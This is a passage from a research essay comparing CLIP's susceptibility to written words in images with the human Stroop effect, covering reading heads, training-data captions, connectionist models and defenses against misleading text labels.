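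The researchers then blocked those heads from contributing to the class token, one after another, starting with the one most focused on text. They skipped any head whose removal didn't help with mislabeled pictures, and stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point. They blocked at most 10.1 percent of the heads, which raised accuracy on mislabeled pictures from ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, by up to 22 points.

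Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, also found heads that deal mainly with text and others that deal mainly with objects. Turning the text heads' attention away from the picture improved object classification by up to 46.9 percent, but reduced it by about 1 percent on ordinary images.

These results show that reading is fairly separate from recognizing objects inside CLIP, so the network doesn't have to read the text in a picture to recognize what else is there. But a CLIP model without its reading heads is more like someone who has lost the ability to read than someone who is holding back from reading. Liu and colleagues' adaptive version comes a little closer to control because it suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on text-free pictures, but this suppression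 still depends on the picture rather than on a goal. Both teams tested objects with wrong labels, so their results don't show whether the same changes would help CLIP name the ink color of a color word.

### How CLIP gets its practice

People learn to read automatically through years of practice, and CLIP's closest equivalent to practice is its training data. OpenAI has not released that data, so Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, analyzed LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images. They used text-recognition software to find the writing in each image and compared it with the caption. They found text in 54.6 percent of the images. A third of all the images had what they call parrot captions, which repeat at least one word that appears in the picture.

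LAION-2B probably contains more captions that repeat text in their images than CLIP's own training set did, because LAION-2B's creators used CLIP to select the image-caption pairs. They discarded pairs with low CLIP similarity scores, and CLIP gives higher scores to pairs in which the caption repeats the text. Lin and colleagues showed this by painting over the text in images. The average similarity between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297, but only to 0.326 when they painted over random areas instead.

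Parrot captions are common even without CLIP filtering. In CC12M, a collection of web images filtered by other means, 37 percent of images contain text. About 6 percent of its caption words also appear in the image, compared with 15 percent in LAION-2B.

To test whether such captions cause CLIP to read, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on different selections of LAION-2B. Models trained only on images containing text were better at reading than models trained on random images or on images without text, but much worse at recognizing objects. After training on 12 million pairs, one of the models trained on images containing text classified 12.9 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 40.9 percent for a model trained on images without text.

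The damage came mainly from captions that repeated the text in their images. In a smaller test on three million pairs, a model trained on images whose text never appeared in the caption scored 19.3 percent, close to the 20.4 percent of a model trained on random images. A model trained on images that contained every word of their captions scored 1.2 percent. A network can match such pairs by reading alone, without learning what anything looks like. But more repetition did not steadily improve reading, possibly because fully repeated captions tend to be short.

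Lin and colleagues also trained a model on 107 million pairs after removing every image in which their software detected text. This is about as close as anyone has come to a CLIP that never learned to read. The average similarity between pictures of written words and the matching text was 0.163 for this model, compared with 0.317 for CLIP. If reading causes CLIP's Stroop errors, this model should name the ink color of a conflicting word much more reliably than CLIP does, and testing that would take little compute.

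CLIP models learn to recognize objects before they learn to read, much as children can recognize and name objects years before they can read. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, trained CLIP models on up to 1.28 billion image-caption pairs and tested them during training. Object recognition improved steadily from the start, but the ability to match a picture of a written caption to the same caption as text appeared abruptly after about 200 million pairs, regardless of the total length of training.

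Two hundred million captions are a lot of reading practice. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a person has taken in 30 million to 400 million words by the age of 20, and the captions would exceed that range at just three words each. The models' reading was shallow at first. Park and colleagues found that the models learned to match a picture of a written caption to text earlier, and much better, than they learned to match it to a photograph of the scene it describes. The smaller models eventually scored above 70 percent at matching written captions to text but only about 10 percent at matching them to photographs.

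No one has traced Stroop interference through a model's training as psychologists have traced it through childhood. Park and colleagues saved 32 intermediate versions of each model, so the experiment could be done. Interference should be nearly absent in the early versions and appear after around 200 million training pairs. In children it later declines, probably because they get better at controlling their responses. CLIP can't develop such control, so its interference would probably stay high.

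## Does the word disturb color naming more than the color disturbs reading?

Stroop's first two experiments showed that, in people, the word disturbs color naming much more than the ink color disturbs reading. Psychologists call this difference the Stroop asymmetry. When the ink color interferes with identifying the word, they call this interference the reverse Stroop effect.

According to *The Stroop legacy*, the usual explanation is that practice has made reading more automatic than color naming, and the more automatic process disturbs the less automatic one. But psychologists have tested this explanation against several others, and not every test has supported it.

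### Giving the color a head start

An older explanation was that people read words faster than they name colors. Stroop's students needed about 410 milliseconds to read each word printed in black and 633 to name the color of each square. If a word's name is ready some 220 milliseconds before a color's name, it can interfere with naming the color, while the color's name comes too late to interfere with reading.

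On this account, a color that appears early enough should disturb reading. Glaser and Glaser tested this in 1982 by separating the word from the color and showing them at slightly different moments. Even a color that appeared 400 milliseconds before the word, nearly twice the gap in Stroop's data, did not slow reading.

Other experimenters slowed reading instead, by printing words upside down or otherwise distorting them. The words still interfered with color naming, even when people read them more slowly than they named colors. When one distortion made reading extremely slow, the ink color also interfered with reading. So relative speed may have some influence, but it can't explain the asymmetry by itself.

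### Twenty days of naming shapes

The effect of practice is hard to test with words because adult participants have already read millions of them. In 1988, MacLeod and Dunbar avoided this problem by using shapes that had no names. They taught people to call four random polygons by the names of colors, then showed them the polygons in conflicting colors, such as the shape called "blue" shown in green.

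Blais and Besner recount that after one day of practice, the colors interfered with naming the shapes, but not the reverse. Midway through the training, each interfered with the other about equally. After 20 days, the shapes interfered with naming the colors, and the colors no longer interfered with naming the shapes.

This is good evidence for practice, since the shapes and colors stayed the same throughout. It also suggests that automaticity comes in degrees. But Blais and Besner note an objection by Roelofs, who argued in 2003 that interference between colors and shapes is fundamentally different from interference between colors and words. One obvious difference is that a printed word, unlike a polygon, spells out its pronunciation.

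Practice has also had less effect on real color words. In a 1998 study, MacLeod trained people to name ink colors for five or ten days. The words then interfered less, but the ink still did not interfere with reading. Stroop found such interference after eight days of practice, but it soon faded. Perhaps a week or two of color naming is too little to offset a lifetime of reading.

### Pointing instead of speaking

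The asymmetry can also reverse without training. In *The Reverse Stroop Effect*, Durgin (2000) had 40 students at Swarthmore College answer by moving a mouse cursor to one of four colored squares in the corners of a screen. Half had to find the square that matched a word's ink color, and the other half had to find the square that matched the color the word named. The neutral stimuli were furniture words such as "lamp" in the ink task and color words in gray in the word task.

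Conflicting ink slowed the word task from 620 milliseconds to 689, and errors rose from 1.3 to 2.9 per session of 120 trials. Conflicting words slowed the ink task only from 522 milliseconds to 531, with no reliable change in errors. Moving the squares around between trials did not change the interference.

| Extra time caused by the conflict | When answering about the ink | When answering about the word |
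|---|---|---|
| Speaking (Stroop) | 74% | 6% |
| Pointing (Durgin) | 2% | 11% |

Pointing at a colored square is hardly an automatic response to a word's ink, so Durgin concluded that automaticity is the wrong explanation for interference in either direction. He attributed the interference to how well words and colors each suit the response. People can easily say a printed word aloud, but they have to translate a color into a name first. When they point, they can match the ink to a square without naming it, but they have to translate the word.

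Later results complicate this a little. In a follow-up, *Translation And Competition Among Internal Representations In A Reverse Stroop Effect* (2003), the ink interfered somewhat more when a square of its color was on the screen, but having that wrong answer available was not the main factor. In *A Reverse Stroop Task With Mouse Tracking* (2016), people moved the mouse toward written words instead of colored squares, and conflicting ink still delayed them, even though matching a word to a word should need no translation. The paper attributes the effect to how strongly people associate a task with a way of responding. People are very used to reading aloud, which would explain why, as the paper notes, ink color typically has no effect on it.

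Durgin's neutral trials also show that pointing made the ink task easier than the word task, by about 100 milliseconds. The easier task therefore disturbs the harder one in both cases, with reading interfering when people speak and color matching interfering when they point. The easier task might interfere for some reason other than finishing first.

### Words that are easier to tell apart

Melara and Algom proposed such a reason in 2003. Part of their theory is what they call dimensional imbalance, which Bugg (2015) defines as the relative accessibility of the relevant and irrelevant information. If people can tell the words apart more easily than the colors, the words will disturb color naming, even if reading is no more habitual than naming colors.

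*Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception* argues that this imbalance was present in virtually all Stroop studies of mental control. People take longer to tell red ink from green ink than to tell the word RED from the word GREEN, unless the experimenter prepares the stimuli to prevent it. Without this preparation, the experimenter can't know how much of the asymmetry comes from the habit of reading and how much from the choice of words and inks.

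Such preparation is possible. In *The perception of number from the separability of the stimulus*, Algom, Dekel and Pansky (1996) used numerals, which have both a value and a printed size, as in a small 8 next to a large 2. They adjusted the stimuli so that people could classify the values slightly better than the sizes in one experiment, much better in another, and worse in two more. Researchers could adjust the words and ink colors in a Stroop experiment in the same way.

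The other part of Melara and Algom's theory, dimensional uncertainty, concerns what the irrelevant information predicts. With four words and four inks paired at random, a quarter of the stimuli would be congruent. Many experimenters make half of them congruent, so each word predicts its ink half the time, which gives people a good reason to attend to the word. CLIP can't pick up such a correlation during a test, because it learns nothing from one test image to the next. But the captions it trained on could have had a similar effect, since they made written words a good guide to the right answer.

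### Asking CLIP both questions

CLIP's asymmetry runs in the same direction as that of people who speak their answers. When Teker and colleagues asked about the word, conflicting ink cost CLIP 2 of 90 answers. When they asked about the ink, conflicting words cost it 72 of 90. We can put a number on the asymmetry by subtracting one congruency effect from the other:

asymmetry = (congruent − incongruent, asked about the color) − (congruent − incongruent, asked about the word)

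The asymmetry is about 78 percentage points for CLIP (80.0 − 2.2) and 94 points for SigLIP-2, which lost no word answers.

These results resemble the human result less than they seem to. Stroop's students did both tasks well, and the asymmetry was in how much extra time each one took. CLIP mostly gives the same answer to both questions. A model that always named the word, whatever the question, would score 100 percent on words and zero on conflicting inks, an asymmetry of 100 points. SigLIP-2 comes close to that. A model that always named the ink would have an equally large asymmetry in the other direction. So for these two models, the asymmetry mainly reflects which answer they give by default.

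CLIP favors the word even when the labels don't specify a task. Teker and colleagues also compared each image with just the names of its word and its ink color, such as "red" and "blue". The word was the closer match for 87 of the 90 incongruent images. Adding a sentence about ink color changes some answers, but not many.

The 2-point effect on reading is also hard to interpret. Two errors in 90 might have nothing to do with the ink, and there are no scores for gray words for comparison. It's equally possible that the ink disturbs CLIP's reading more than the errors suggest, since CLIP could rank the right word first for almost every image but by a smaller margin when the ink conflicts. Stroop's students also read nearly every word correctly, and the small delay showed only in their reading times. The nearest equivalent for CLIP would be the difference in similarity between the right label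 and the runner-up, measured separately for congruent and incongruent words.

### Forty-seven models that take instructions

Generative vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in text, are better suited to this comparison because the question can affect how they process the picture. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 47 of them in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*. Some were commercial, and the rest were open models with 1 billion to 110 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

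Their Stroop images used 15 colors, with random fonts, sizes, positions and backgrounds. They also put labels on photographs of objects, such as a tennis racket labeled "skateboard". For the same pictures, they asked a model to identify the text in one question and the color or object in another. Each question had two possible answers.

With objects, 35 of the 47 models scored more than five percentage points higher on the text. The average score was 82.0 percent for text and 72.1 percent for objects. With colors, 37 of 43 models had a gap of at most five points between their scores on the two questions. Of the other six, four did better on the text and two on the color.

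Most of these models therefore show no sign of CLIP's strong preference for words over colors, though a few may still have it. Wang and colleagues report an average gap of 8.4 points in favor of text on the Stroop images. Since 37 models had gaps of less than five points, the four text-preferring models must have averaged at least 46 points better on text to produce that figure. However, in the paper's average scores by task, colors are about half a point ahead of words, so the two sets of figures may not cover the same models.

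A gap between two scores isn't a measure of interference, either. A model could do worse on objects than on text just because objects are harder to recognize, with or without a misleading label. The congruency effects are more useful, and Wang and colleagues give these separately for the two Stroop questions:

| Accuracy lost to conflict (percentage points) | Asked about the color | Asked about the word | Asymmetry |
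|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (Teker and colleagues) | 80.0 | 2.2 | 77.8 |
| SigLIP-2 (Teker and colleagues) | 94.4 | 0 | 94.4 |
| Generative models, average (Wang and colleagues) | 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The generative models' asymmetry is in the same direction as the human one, but neither of the two effects behind it is statistically significant. On these images, there's not much evidence that either the word or the ink color disturbs the models, and no good evidence that the word disturbs them more.

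### Why the results differ so much

The type of model probably explains a good deal. CLIP encodes the word and the ink color in a single vector before it receives any question. A generative model usually receives many vectors, for different parts of the picture, and processes them together with the question. LLaVA, one of six generative models that Teker and colleagues also tested, gets its image vectors from a version of CLIP. It correctly named the ink color of 54.4 percent of the incongruent words, compared with 20 percent for CLIP. The comparison isn't clean, because the CLIP inside LLaVA is larger than the one they tested separately, but it suggests that CLIP's encoder captures more about the ink color than CLIP's answers show.

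But being generative is not enough, since Kosmos-2, another of the six, never named only the ink color of an incongruent word. All six models date from 2022 to 2024, and most are much smaller than the largest models on Wang and colleagues' list. Both studies predate the best models of late 2026, so neither shows how those models would do.

The wording of the question matters too. Teker and colleagues asked most of the generative models "What color is the word in this image?", deliberately leaving it unclear whether this meant the ink or the color the word names. Someone who answers "red" to RED in blue ink has arguably understood the question differently rather than made a mistake. With clearer questions, Qwen2-VL, the most capable of the six, named the ink from 24 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the phrasing. That range is wide enough to cover almost all of the difference between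 the two studies.

The answer format could also have helped Wang and colleagues' models, since a random guess is right half the time with two options but a tenth of the time with ten colors. I doubt this explains much, though.

These models averaged 93 percent when the ink color conflicted with the word. If the wrong option was the written word, a model that always named the word would have scored zero on those trials.

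Wang and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference between objects and colors. Recognizing a color may be about as easy for a model as reading a word, while recognizing an object is harder, so text would have an advantage only over objects. They did not test this explanation, but it is similar to Melara and Algom's account of the human asymmetry.

### Green stop signs and red exit signs

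If ease matters more than reading as such, a vivid enough color should be able to override a word, even in CLIP. Teker and colleagues examined this using ten scenes from FLUX.1, an image generator. They gave CLIP two descriptions of each scene, one of the written words and one of the color or other main visual cue, and recorded which fit the scene better.

| Scene | Better match | Share |
|---|---|---|
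| STOP on a green sign | Color | 83% |
| "Low battery" with a green icon | Color | 96% |
| OFF in green neon | Color | 99.8% |
| GO on a red traffic light | Color | 78% |
| CONNECTED with a red, crossed-out Wi-Fi icon | Color | 99.98% |
| DO NOT ENTER on a green sign | Word | 95% |
| DO NOT ENTER on a red sign | Word | 99.5% |
| EXIT on a red sign | Word | 99.9% |
| Speed limit of 120 on a blue sign | Word | 99.9% |
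| LEFT with an arrow pointing right | Word | 94% |

The word wins in five scenes and the color or icon wins in five, but several of the word's wins don't involve a conflict between a word and a color. Red is the normal color for a DO NOT ENTER sign, and red exit signs are common in the United States. A blue speed limit sign is unusual but doesn't contradict the number on it, and the problem with LEFT is the arrow. The color or icon wins in five of the six scenes where it does contradict the words.

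Teker and colleagues attribute the results to salience: words dominate on signs full of text, and color dominates where it is strong or part of an icon. That's plausible, and it fits CLIP's tendency to answer with the background color when a word appears on a colored background. But they didn't measure salience separately, and it isn't obvious why the word should stand out more on a red EXIT sign than on a green STOP sign.

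The scenes also test something different from the Stroop images. When RED is printed in blue, "red" is the wrong answer for the ink color, but a green stop sign is green and does say STOP, so both descriptions are true. CLIP's choice shows which description it rates as the better match, and that could depend on the wording of the descriptions, which the paper doesn't list. Ten scenes with unknown wording are enough to show that CLIP doesn't always favor the word, but not to explain why.

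### The control that is missing

Separating reading from salience would require measuring how well CLIP can tell the ten words apart when no color conflicts, and the ten inks apart when no word conflicts. Teker and colleagues had suitable pictures, including gray words and blocks of solid color. They used these to study CLIP's embeddings and found that words were more distinct than colors, but they did not report how accurately CLIP labels the pictures.

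The existing scores suggest that reading words is easier for CLIP than naming ink colors. It read 99.5 percent of the words in the large set of varied images, but named the ink color of only about 86 percent of the nonwords. This gap of 13 or 14 points is much smaller than the 78-point asymmetry, but two tasks can differ greatly in difficulty even when both scores are this close to 100 percent. The two scores also come from different sets of images.

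The next step would be to make the words and inks equally easy to tell apart, as Algom and colleagues did with numerals. Blurring the letters or using words that look more alike would make reading harder, and dropping the most easily confused inks would make color naming easier. Teker and colleagues took a step in this direction by lowering the contrast, but they didn't check whether the words and inks had become equally easy. If they were, and CLIP still answered with the word most of the time, written words would need some advantage beyond being easy to tell apart. If the asymmetry disappeared, or reversed once the inks became easier than the words, CLIP's bias would look more like a general tendency to answer with whatever it can distinguish best.

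## What makes the word win, in people and in models?

Practice and how easily people can tell the words and inks apart both help predict which Stroop task will suffer, but neither explains how one process slows another. *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990) proposes a mechanism, modeled as a small neural network that performs both tasks. According to *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, researchers have since changed the network's labels and applied it to "a remarkably wide range of different phenomena". The network is small enough to work through by hand, and its parts suggest what to look for inside CLIP.

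### Two pathways and a task unit

The network deals with only two colors, red and green. It has one pathway for ink colors and another for words. Each pathway starts with two input units, one for red and one for green, which connect to two intermediate units. The intermediate units of both pathways connect to the same two output units, for the responses "red" and "green". The pathways can help or hinder each other because they share these output units.

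Each unit has an activation between 0 and 1. To calculate it, the network multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its connection, adds up the results to get the net input, and applies the logistic function:

activation = 1 / (1 + exp(−net input))

This gives an S-shaped curve. A net input of 0 produces an activation of 0.5, and raising it to 1 increases the activation to 0.73. Raising the net input from −4 to −3 increases the activation only from 0.02 to 0.05. The same signal therefore has much more effect on a unit near the middle of its range than on one near the bottom.

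Cohen and colleagues trained the network with backpropagation, a standard method of adjusting connections to reduce errors. Every round of training included both words, but each color had only a one in ten chance of appearing, so the network got about ten times as much practice at reading. It never saw a word and a color together during training. Both pathways started with equally strong connections from input to intermediate units and weak, random ones from there to the output. Training left the word pathway stronger at both stages:

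| Connection strength after training | Word pathway | Color pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Input to intermediate units | 2.63 | 2.20 |
| Intermediate to output units | 2.5 | 1.3 |

Ratios from 5:1 to 20:1 worked about as well as 10:1 once the researchers had adjusted other settings, so the 10:1 ratio is not a measurement of how much people read.

The last two units represent the task. Every intermediate unit has a built-in input of −4, which makes it almost unresponsive. Turning on the color-naming unit adds 4 to both intermediate units in the color pathway, which brings them to the steep part of their response curve. This lets more color information through without favoring red over green, while the word pathway stays at −4.

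### One trial by hand

Suppose the network has to name the ink color when the word GREEN appears in red. In the color pathway, the intermediate unit for red receives a net input of 2.20 − 4 + 4 = 2.20, which gives an activation of 0.90. The unit for green receives −2.20, which gives 0.10. In the word pathway, the unit for GREEN receives 2.63 − 4 = −1.37, which gives 0.20, and the activation of the unit for RED is near zero.

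Each intermediate unit excites the output unit for its own color and inhibits the other. The net input to "red" is therefore

1.3 × (0.90 − 0.10) − 2.5 × (0.20 − 0) = 1.04 − 0.50 = 0.54

This gives "red" an activation of 0.63 and "green" 0.37. The right answer is ahead, but without the word it would have reached 0.74.

Now turn off the color-naming unit. The intermediate unit for red ink receives only 2.20 − 4 = −1.80, and its activation falls from 0.90 to 0.14. Nothing changes in the word pathway. The net input to "red" becomes

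1.3 × 0.14 − 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.18 − 0.50 = −0.32

"Red" now has an activation of 0.42 and "green" has 0.58, so the word wins. The same connections produce a correct but weakened answer with the task input and a wrong answer without it.

To turn activations into response times, the model gives each response a running total that starts at zero. At every step it adds a random amount to each total, averaging 0.1 times that response's lead over the other one. The first total to reach 1 determines the response. With activations of 0.63 and 0.37, the average gain is about 0.026 a step, so "red" takes about 38 steps. The same calculation for other trials gives:

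| Trial | Activation of the right response | Steps to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Name the ink, no word | 0.74 | 21 |
| Name the ink, conflicting word | 0.63 | 38 |
| Name the ink, matching word | 0.82 | 15 |
| Read the word, no ink color | 0.90 | 13 |
| Read the word, conflicting ink | 0.88 | 13 |

These step counts leave out random noise and the time activation takes to build up, both of which the full simulations include. They still show the main human results. Reading is faster than color naming, and conflict slows color naming a lot but barely affects reading.

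A conflicting word also slows the model's response more (by 17 steps) than a matching word speeds it up (by about 6). Psychologists had found the same imbalance in people, and some had proposed separate mechanisms for interference and facilitation. In the model, a single mechanism produces both. The correct response is already on the upper part of the activation curve, where adding input raises its activation less than removing the same amount lowers it.

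### Where the model fits people and where it doesn't

The model explains why showing the color before the word doesn't interfere with reading. The color pathway is weak and the task unit doesn't strengthen it, so little of the color signal reaches the output, however early the color appears. In the simulation, an early color did slow reading slightly, whereas Glaser and Glaser found no such effect in people.

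Cohen and colleagues also simulated MacLeod and Dunbar's experiment with named shapes. They added an untrained pathway for shapes and gave it as many practice trials as people had received. The simulation reproduced the reversal seen in people after practice. With the same connections, the color pathway was weaker than the word pathway but initially stronger than the shape pathway. On this account, whether a process looks automatic depends on the process it competes with.

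Reading also depends on attention in the model. Reducing the task input slowed both reading and color naming, though color naming needed more input to reach the same speed. This agrees with the evidence from people that reading a word takes some attention.

The model matches people less well in other respects. After five of their 20 days of practice, shapes and colors interfered strongly with each other in people, but only a little in the model. The model was also too slow at naming shapes early on, until the researchers added an extra pathway for unpracticed tasks. When a word appears more than 200 milliseconds before the color, it causes people very little interference, but in the model the interference grows. The researchers suggest that people get used to the word, a process their model lacks.

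The model's creators also set the strength of attention separately for each experiment, with the built-in input ranging from −4.0 to −4.9, which gave them some freedom to fit the model to the results. In 1998, Kanne and colleagues published simulations that did not fit their own data well. The model's creators replied that the poor fit arose partly because the simulations had not kept every attended unit in its most sensitive range.

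A larger omission is that the model has no mechanism for interpreting the instructions. Cohen and colleagues assume that some other part of the mind does this and turns on the right unit. Their model explains how control works once it is in place, but not how people establish it.

Other theories don't rely on the strength of connections. Gordon Logan proposed in 1988 that every encounter with a stimulus leaves its own memory, and that the first memory retrieved determines the response. Cohen and colleagues object that a color with a long enough head start should then interfere with reading. Ardi Roelofs's 2003 model attributes the asymmetry to the layout of the language system. In that model, a printed word has a direct route to its pronunciation, while a color reaches its name only through a concept. Durgin's pointing experiment fits this kind of account because pointing at a matching color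 doesn't require a name.

### Longer vectors for words

No one designed CLIP with separate pathways for words and colors, so researchers have to look for differences in strength in what it learned. Teker and colleagues started with the embeddings of whole pictures. They used a measure from neuroscience called representational dissimilarity, which for two embeddings *a* and *b* is

dissimilarity = 1 − cos(*a*, *b*)

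A value of 0 means the two vectors point the same way, and higher values mean CLIP represents the pictures more differently. The researchers calculated this value for every pair of pictures within three groups: ten blocks of solid color, ten gray words and ten colored words. Subtracting the values for the solid blocks from those for the colored words shows how much adding words separates the pictures. Subtracting the values for the gray words instead shows how much adding color separates them.

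For example, if two color blocks had a dissimilarity of 0.10 and the matching colored words had one of 0.25, the words would have added 0.15. Words separated the pictures more than colors did. The comparison is imperfect because replacing a solid block with thin letters on white removes most of the color as well as adding a word.

Next, Teker and colleagues tried to change the word or the ink by editing the embedding. To represent red ink, they averaged the embeddings of pictures with red lettering, using only the vector entries that stayed fairly constant from one picture to the next. They represented the word RED in the same way, using pictures of that word. To change RED to BLUE, they calculated

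edited embedding = original − average for RED + average for BLUE

and scaled the result back to a length of 1. They counted the edit as a success if the embedding was now closer to the label for the new word than to the label for the old one. They did the same for inks.

| Change to the embedding | Success | New label's average lead over the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 100% | 0.0934 |
| Ink | 36.67% | −0.0017 |
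| Both | 100% | 0.1172 |

A likely reason is that the vectors from one word to another are longer than those from one ink to another, with mean lengths of 6.36 and 2.99. (Vectors scaled to a length of 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so these lengths were presumably measured before scaling.) The ink vectors also point in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.79 (an angle of about 38 degrees), so moving along one does little to distinguish a particular ink from the others.

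The result for ink looks clearer from its success rate than it is. An average lead of −0.0017 means the edited embeddings were, on average, about equally close to the old and new colors. Some edits may have moved the embedding a long way toward the new color but still left it slightly closer to the old one.

Teker and colleagues also acknowledge that their method "likely underestimates steerability" for ink if color information is more spread out than their averages capture. This is plausible because pictures in red ink contain many different words, which change many entries of the vector. Keeping only the stable entries discards any that carry information about both the word and the ink. CLIP can name the ink of most nonwords, so its embedding must contain more usable color information than the method detected.

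The paper is also inconsistent about which pictures went into the averages. The main text describes averaging all pictures with a given word or ink, but the appendix describes averaging only the congruent ones. The main text is probably right, because congruent pictures alone would give the same average for the word RED and for red ink.

The longer word vectors are still a plausible reason for CLIP's answers. But Teker and colleagues compared only two features, words and ink colors, which is too few to show that features with longer vectors are generally easier to change.

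### Neurons for colors, words and both

Arias and colleagues looked at individual neurons in a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, which builds up large patterns from small ones layer by layer. For each neuron, they collected the parts of their Stroop images that activated it most. They then calculated how much of that activation came from images with a particular color label:

selectivity for color *c* = activation from top images containing *c* / activation from all top images

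They calculated this separately for the word, the lettering and the background, and sorted the neurons into types:

| Type of neuron | What activates it | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Color | One color, in the lettering or the background | Early layers |
| Any word | Written words, whatever their color or meaning | Deep layers |
| Color word | One color name, in any ink | Increasingly common in deeper layers |
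| Multimodal color | One color as a word, an ink and a background | Early layers |

A remaining group hardly responded to the Stroop images. Many of the early color neurons preferred black, white or gray. Arias and colleagues think these neurons mostly detect edges and basic shapes.

The increase in word neurons with depth fits the evidence from OpenCLIP that reading happens in the second half of the network. The early multimodal neurons are more surprising, because previous researchers had found such neurons only in deep layers. Arias and colleagues explain that color is a simpler property than being a spider, for example, so CLIP could combine its different forms in earlier layers.

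It's also possible that some of the early neurons respond to parts of words rather than whole words. The images contained only eleven words, and YELLOW is the only one with a double L, so a neuron that detected the double L would look like a neuron for the word. Testing the neurons on words such as "pillow" would help settle this.

CLIP also has a slightly smaller share of color-selective neurons than typical object-recognition networks. Arias and colleagues suggest that initial training on ImageNet produced color neurons, and that learning to read then turned some of them into pattern detectors. But OpenAI trained CLIP from scratch, so there were no earlier neurons to convert. Learning to read may still have left fewer neurons for color, but counting neurons can't show whether it did, or how much each type affects the answer.

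### Turning the reading down

Researchers can test causes more directly by interfering with the network. In 2022 Joanna Materzyńska, Antonio Torralba and David Bau learned a projection, a fixed calculation that keeps some directions of a vector and removes others, and applied it to CLIP's finished embeddings. Liu and colleagues credit them with showing that written and visual information are separable, but note that they did not find which parts of the network were responsible. The 180 photographs by Materzyńska's team of objects with misleading handwritten notes became a standard test.

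Besides blocking the reading heads, Hufe and colleagues tried strengthening and weakening them. Each head divides its attention between the patches of the picture and the class token, and attention to the class token brings in nothing new from the picture. The researchers fixed the class token's share at values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

The larger the share, the less effective the misleading text became, which is good evidence that the reading heads carry the text that misleads CLIP. In one example, a picture of a firearm had the word "banana" on it. The original model gave 96.8 percent to "banana" and 3.2 percent to "firearm". With the reading heads turned down, it gave 75.4 percent to "firearm".

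Completely blocking the heads raised accuracy by up to 31 points across several sets of mislabeled pictures. On ordinary pictures, accuracy mostly stayed within a point of its original level. The largest loss was 1.74 points, on photographs of aircraft.

Hufe and colleagues also compared their method with Defense-Prefix, which Hiroki Azuma and Yusuke Matsui published in 2023. It leaves the image encoder alone and adds a learned vector to the text of every label. For one large version of CLIP, the accuracies were:

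| Pictures | Original | Reading heads blocked | Defense-Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with misleading notes (RTA-100) | 55.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| 180 with misleading notes (Materzyńska and colleagues) | 51.1% | 65.0% | 82.8% |
| 110 with misleading notes (PAINT) | 60.0% | 69.1% | 71.8% |
| Ordinary pictures (ImageNet-100) | 79.9% | 79.6% | 81.7% |

The prefix did at least as well in every row, although it needs labeled training examples. Defense-Prefix doesn't change the image vector, which still encodes the misleading word. The object must therefore still be recoverable from many of the vectors that CLIP misclassifies. This means some of CLIP's errors come from how the labels weight the information in the image vector, not just from the image encoder.

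These gains may not carry over to ink colors, which may leave a weaker trace in the embedding than objects do.

### CLIP has no task unit

Parts of Cohen and colleagues' 1990 model have a fairly good counterpart in CLIP. Liu and colleagues found something like separate pathways by looking at which images activate the features within each attention head. Some features respond to images that look alike, such as pictures of Siamese cats, and others respond to images that share little except similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". The researchers measured this difference by averaging the cosine similarity between the images that activate a feature. Many heads have almost entirely one kind of feature or the other, though the split is incomplete, and the researchers left the heads in between unclassified. Both kinds of head contribute to the same class token, much as the two pathways in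 Cohen and colleagues' model meet at the output.

CLIP also has unequal strengths, with word vectors about 2.1 times as long as its ink vectors. In the 1990 model, the word connections to the output are about 1.9 times as strong as the color connections. The two ratios measure different things, so their closeness is a coincidence, but the imbalances may have a similar cause. The captions in CLIP's training data often repeated the words in the pictures, which gave it a lot of practice at reading.

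Consistency may matter as much as the amount of practice. Cohen and colleagues note that a sequence of letters almost always stands for the same word, whereas people associate the color red with heat, embarrassment and stopping as well as with its name. Captions probably show a similar difference. A picture containing the word RED is fairly likely to have "red" in its caption, but the caption for a picture of a tomato may well mention the tomato and not its color.

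Roelofs's explanation is harder to apply to CLIP, because letters and colors enter through the same pixels and pass through the same encoder, with no built-in shortcut from a printed word to a label. Training can therefore give words an advantage without such a shortcut, though people may still have one.

CLIP's image encoder has no task unit, so it gets no information about the question. In the hand-worked trial, removing the task input was enough to change the answer from the ink color to the word, and CLIP is always in roughly that position. Unequal strength could therefore explain why words interfere in both people and CLIP, while the missing task input could explain why CLIP, unlike people, usually gives the wrong answer.

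The labels give CLIP some control, but only after the image encoder has finished. Cohen and colleagues simulated a comparable kind of selection by modeling a 1985 experiment by Kevin Dunbar, in which people named pictures of five animals with words written on them. Naming took 657 milliseconds without a conflicting word, 748 with the name of an animal outside the set, and 781 with the name of another animal in the set. Cohen and colleagues reproduced this pattern by giving the output units for animals outside the set an extra input of −0.1, which made them slightly less responsive.

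CLIP's list of labels is stricter, because CLIP can never answer with a word outside it. This helps with a nonword like GRIV but not with RED, since "red" has to be on the list as a possible ink color. The sentence around the labels helps only a little. Defense-Prefix shows that a learned addition to the labels can help much more, at least for objects. Generative models process the picture together with the question, so they have more opportunity to use the task earlier.

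Researchers could next turn down CLIP's reading heads and ask it for the ink color of conflicting words. CLIP correctly names the ink color of about 78 percent of nonwords. If it then did about as well on conflicting words, the strength of the word would explain most of its Stroop errors. If it still did badly, that would suggest a weak representation of the ink color, or reading that the researchers had failed to turn off.

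## Does the meaning of a word written over a picture matter?

Cohen and colleagues' network contains only two words, and both are possible answers, so it can't show whether a conflicting word's meaning affects how much it interferes. In people, meaning has a small effect. For example, someone naming a picture of a dog is slightly slower if the word on it is "cat" than if it is "chair". The most direct test of CLIP, published in January 2022, found no such effect, but it could easily have missed one.

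### Naming pictures with words on them

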